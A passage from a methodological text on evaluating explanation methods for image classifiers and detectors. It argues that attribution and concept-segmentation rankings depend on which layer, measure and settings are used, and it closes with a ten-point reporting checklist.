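| Input×Gradient, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The correlation of 0.78 comes from a narrower kernel than the one reported to outperform Grad-CAM. It also compares only scores, so two maps could highlight different parts of the target and still get similar scores. A kernel with K = 257 has a standard deviation of 64 pixels, four times the spacing between cells in VGG19's last convolutional map. The smoothed map still explains the whole network, but it loses the fine detail that usually justifies working at the input.

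Smoothing helped Input×Gradient much less in networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNet152, than in VGG19, which doesn't use it. Batch normalisation centres each channel around zero and rescales it. In a network built from linear layers and steps that set negative values to zero, the Input×Gradient scores of all pixels add up to the class score, apart from the contribution of constant offsets. Blurring the scores therefore approximates the contribution of a neighbourhood, as long as the offsets are unimportant. Rao and colleagues argue that centring makes the signs of the next layer's inputs close to random, so the offsets determine whether a feature counts for or against a class. When they tested a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, larger smoothing kernels no longer improved the results systematically.

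Suppose a unit's normalisation subtracts 10 and the next step sets negative values to zero, so an input of 12 gives an output of 2. Input×Gradient gives the input a score of 12, because the derivative is 1 and the method leaves out the offset of −10. Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 2, because its scores always add up to the change in output from the baseline. This may be why smoothing still improved Integrated Gradients in ResNets.

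### Concept segmentation methods at matched layers

The same confound affects methods that locate concepts, because their scores also depend on the layer. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* avoids it by testing every method at the same two or three layers in each of its six networks. The methods include the single-channel method of Network Dissection, ordinary Net2Vec vectors, Net2Vec vectors restricted to 16 channels, LoCEs, and averages of LoCEs over a cluster or over all examples of a concept.

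Single channels did worst. LoCEs did best, with the largest lead in the shallower layers. In DETR, using the IoU scores from the section on small objects, LoCEs led Net2Vec by 0.30 at the third stage of the backbone and by 0.12 at the second encoder block. When each method used whichever of these two layers gave it the higher score, the lead was 0.19. The size of the lead therefore depends on the choice of layer, even within the same network.

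The LoCE scores come from the same photographs the vectors were fitted to. With 768 weights for the 196 patches of ViT-Base, a LoCE can generally produce any pattern of patch scores, just as a probe on a wide layer can fit random labels. The study's argument that a linear model is too simple to overfit a single image therefore doesn't always hold. A useful control is to fit a LoCE to the mask from a different photograph. If its IoU is nearly as high as with the correct mask, the score is weak evidence about the concept.

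The averaged LoCEs make a fairer comparison with Net2Vec, because one vector is then applied to many images. Averages over all examples of a concept scored about the same as 16-channel Net2Vec and lower than ordinary Net2Vec. Cluster averages matched ordinary Net2Vec or did slightly better. The study used the best-matching cluster average, which would raise the score if the match was chosen using the true mask. The large lead of LoCEs therefore comes mainly from fitting a separate vector to each image, so they are better suited to exploring how a concept varies than to finding it in new images.

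Using identical settings for all methods can be unfair to single channels. For every method, the study marked each cell where σ of the score exceeds ½. This threshold suits Net2Vec and LoCE vectors, whose training pushes concept cells above it and other cells below it. For a single channel, however, σ exceeds ½ whenever the activation is positive, even if it is weak. The original Network Dissection method marks only the cells with the strongest activations, so the shared threshold may account for some of the gap between single channels and fitted vectors.

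### Different rankings at the same layer

The choice of method still matters when the layers match. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared attribution maps from training with the pretrained backbone frozen to maps from after fine-tuning. They used 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that corrected mistakes could not explain a change in the maps.

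Both attribution methods worked at the penultimate convolutional layer. LayerCAM weights each cell by its own derivative, while Grad-CAM++ gives each channel one weight based on higher-order derivatives. The table shows how similar the maps from the two points in training were. The IoU compares the regions that exceed 0.2 after scaling each map to between 0 and 1, and the correlation compares the full maps:

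| Network | LayerCAM, IoU | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, IoU | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The network with the most stable explanations, measured by IoU, is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that testing one method is not enough to call a network's explanations stable. They recommend testing at least two methods with different mathematical foundations or limiting the claim to the method tested.

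The ranking also depends on the measure, so their data support an even narrower claim. ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods by correlation, but the least stable under both by IoU. Large regions may explain some of this. Two unrelated regions that each cover 80% of an image have an expected IoU of about 0.67, so a low threshold, which produces large regions, can give a high IoU for maps that have little in common. InceptionV3's high IoU and low correlation under LayerCAM would fit this explanation.

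The experiment also controls for layer better when comparing methods than when comparing networks, because the penultimate convolutional layer can have a different grid and role in each architecture. One dataset and three networks are too few to establish that dense connections make explanations more stable, which Elangovan and Ting offer only as a hypothesis.

### When different layers are a fair choice

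Comparing methods at their default settings is reasonable for someone who will use the chosen tool with those settings. A radiologist who sees only the finished map has no reason to care whether its quality comes from the method or the layer. The result of such a comparison applies to "Grad-CAM at the last layer" and doesn't show that Grad-CAM's formula is better.

Comparing each method at its own best layer is also fair, provided the analyst chooses the layers on validation images and compares the methods on new ones. Otherwise the best layer's score is partly luck. Each method should also have the same number of candidate layers, because a method tried at twelve layers has more chances to score well than one tried only at its default layer.

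Comparing methods at the same layer can still favour one of them, because a coarse map affects them differently. Occlusion, for example, covers part of the map and records how the output changes. Rao and colleagues used a patch 16 pixels wide at the input and 5 cells wide at the later layers. Each photograph in their image grid is 224 pixels wide, so the patch covers 7% of its width at the input, 36% in VGG19's last map and 71% in ResNet152's. A patch that large often overlaps the neighbouring photograph, which slightly lowered Occlusion's DiFull scores at later layers. A coarse map also limits the IoU achievable for masks of small objects.

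The best way to avoid mistaking a layer-specific result for a general one is to compare the methods at several matched layers. If one method leads at every layer tested, the result doesn't depend on which of those layers is used. If the curves cross, as those of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients do in the invented example, any claim that one method is better has to specify the layer.

### Matching layers in transformers and detectors

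Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to future work, and Elangovan and Ting tested neither transformers nor detectors. Their results may not carry over to transformers or detectors, where "the same layer" needs a more careful definition.

In a transformer that classifies from the class token, the output of the last block is a poor counterpart to the last convolutional map. The class score doesn't depend on the patch vectors in that output, so Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM all return empty maps there. The last useful block output comes from the block before it. A plain transformer keeps the same grid throughout, so methods can be compared at different depths without also changing the resolution. For a disconnected test, running the four photographs separately, each with its own class token, prevents attention from carrying information between them.

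With a detector, the methods have to explain the same score for the same box, using the same feature map, and that map must feed into the box's prediction. If one method is applied at the stride-8 map and another at the stride-32 map, differences between their results could come from the layer rather than the method, even though both maps belong to the neck. A grid test also needs a rule for choosing the box, such as taking the box with the highest IoU with the object in the target photograph.

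Even a large benchmark may not control any of this. Before relying on a ranking of methods for transformers or detectors, readers should check whether it lists the layer used for each method. If it doesn't, the ranking applies only to that benchmark's software settings.

### What to report

A comparison of explanation methods should state:

1. **The output.** Name the class score, probability or objectness that the methods explain, and for a detector the rule for choosing the box.
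2. **The layer.** Give its name, relative depth and stride, and whether the activations come before or after the nonlinearity. For a transformer, add the module and the tokens.
3. **Matched scores.** Show every method at the input, a middle layer and the last usable layer, and mark each method's default.
4. **Method settings.** Include the baseline for Integrated Gradients, the rules for LRP and its treatment of batch normalisation, and the size of an occluding patch in both cells and pixels.
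5. **Processing of the maps.** State the interpolation, smoothing width and threshold, and whether negative values count. If one method's maps are smoothed, show the others with the same smoothing.
6. **Reference values.** Give the score of an even map, or the IoU expected from unrelated masks of the same size.
7. **Choice of layer.** Say which images decided it and how many layers each method could choose from.
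8. **Fitting data.** For concept vectors, say whether the test images took part in the fit. For vectors fitted to single images, add the result for a mask from another photograph.
9. **Variation.** Report the spread across images and, for claims about an architecture, across separately trained networks.
10. **Scope.** State the conclusion for the method, layer, network and measure tested, for example "on VGG19, Integrated Gradients localises about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer".
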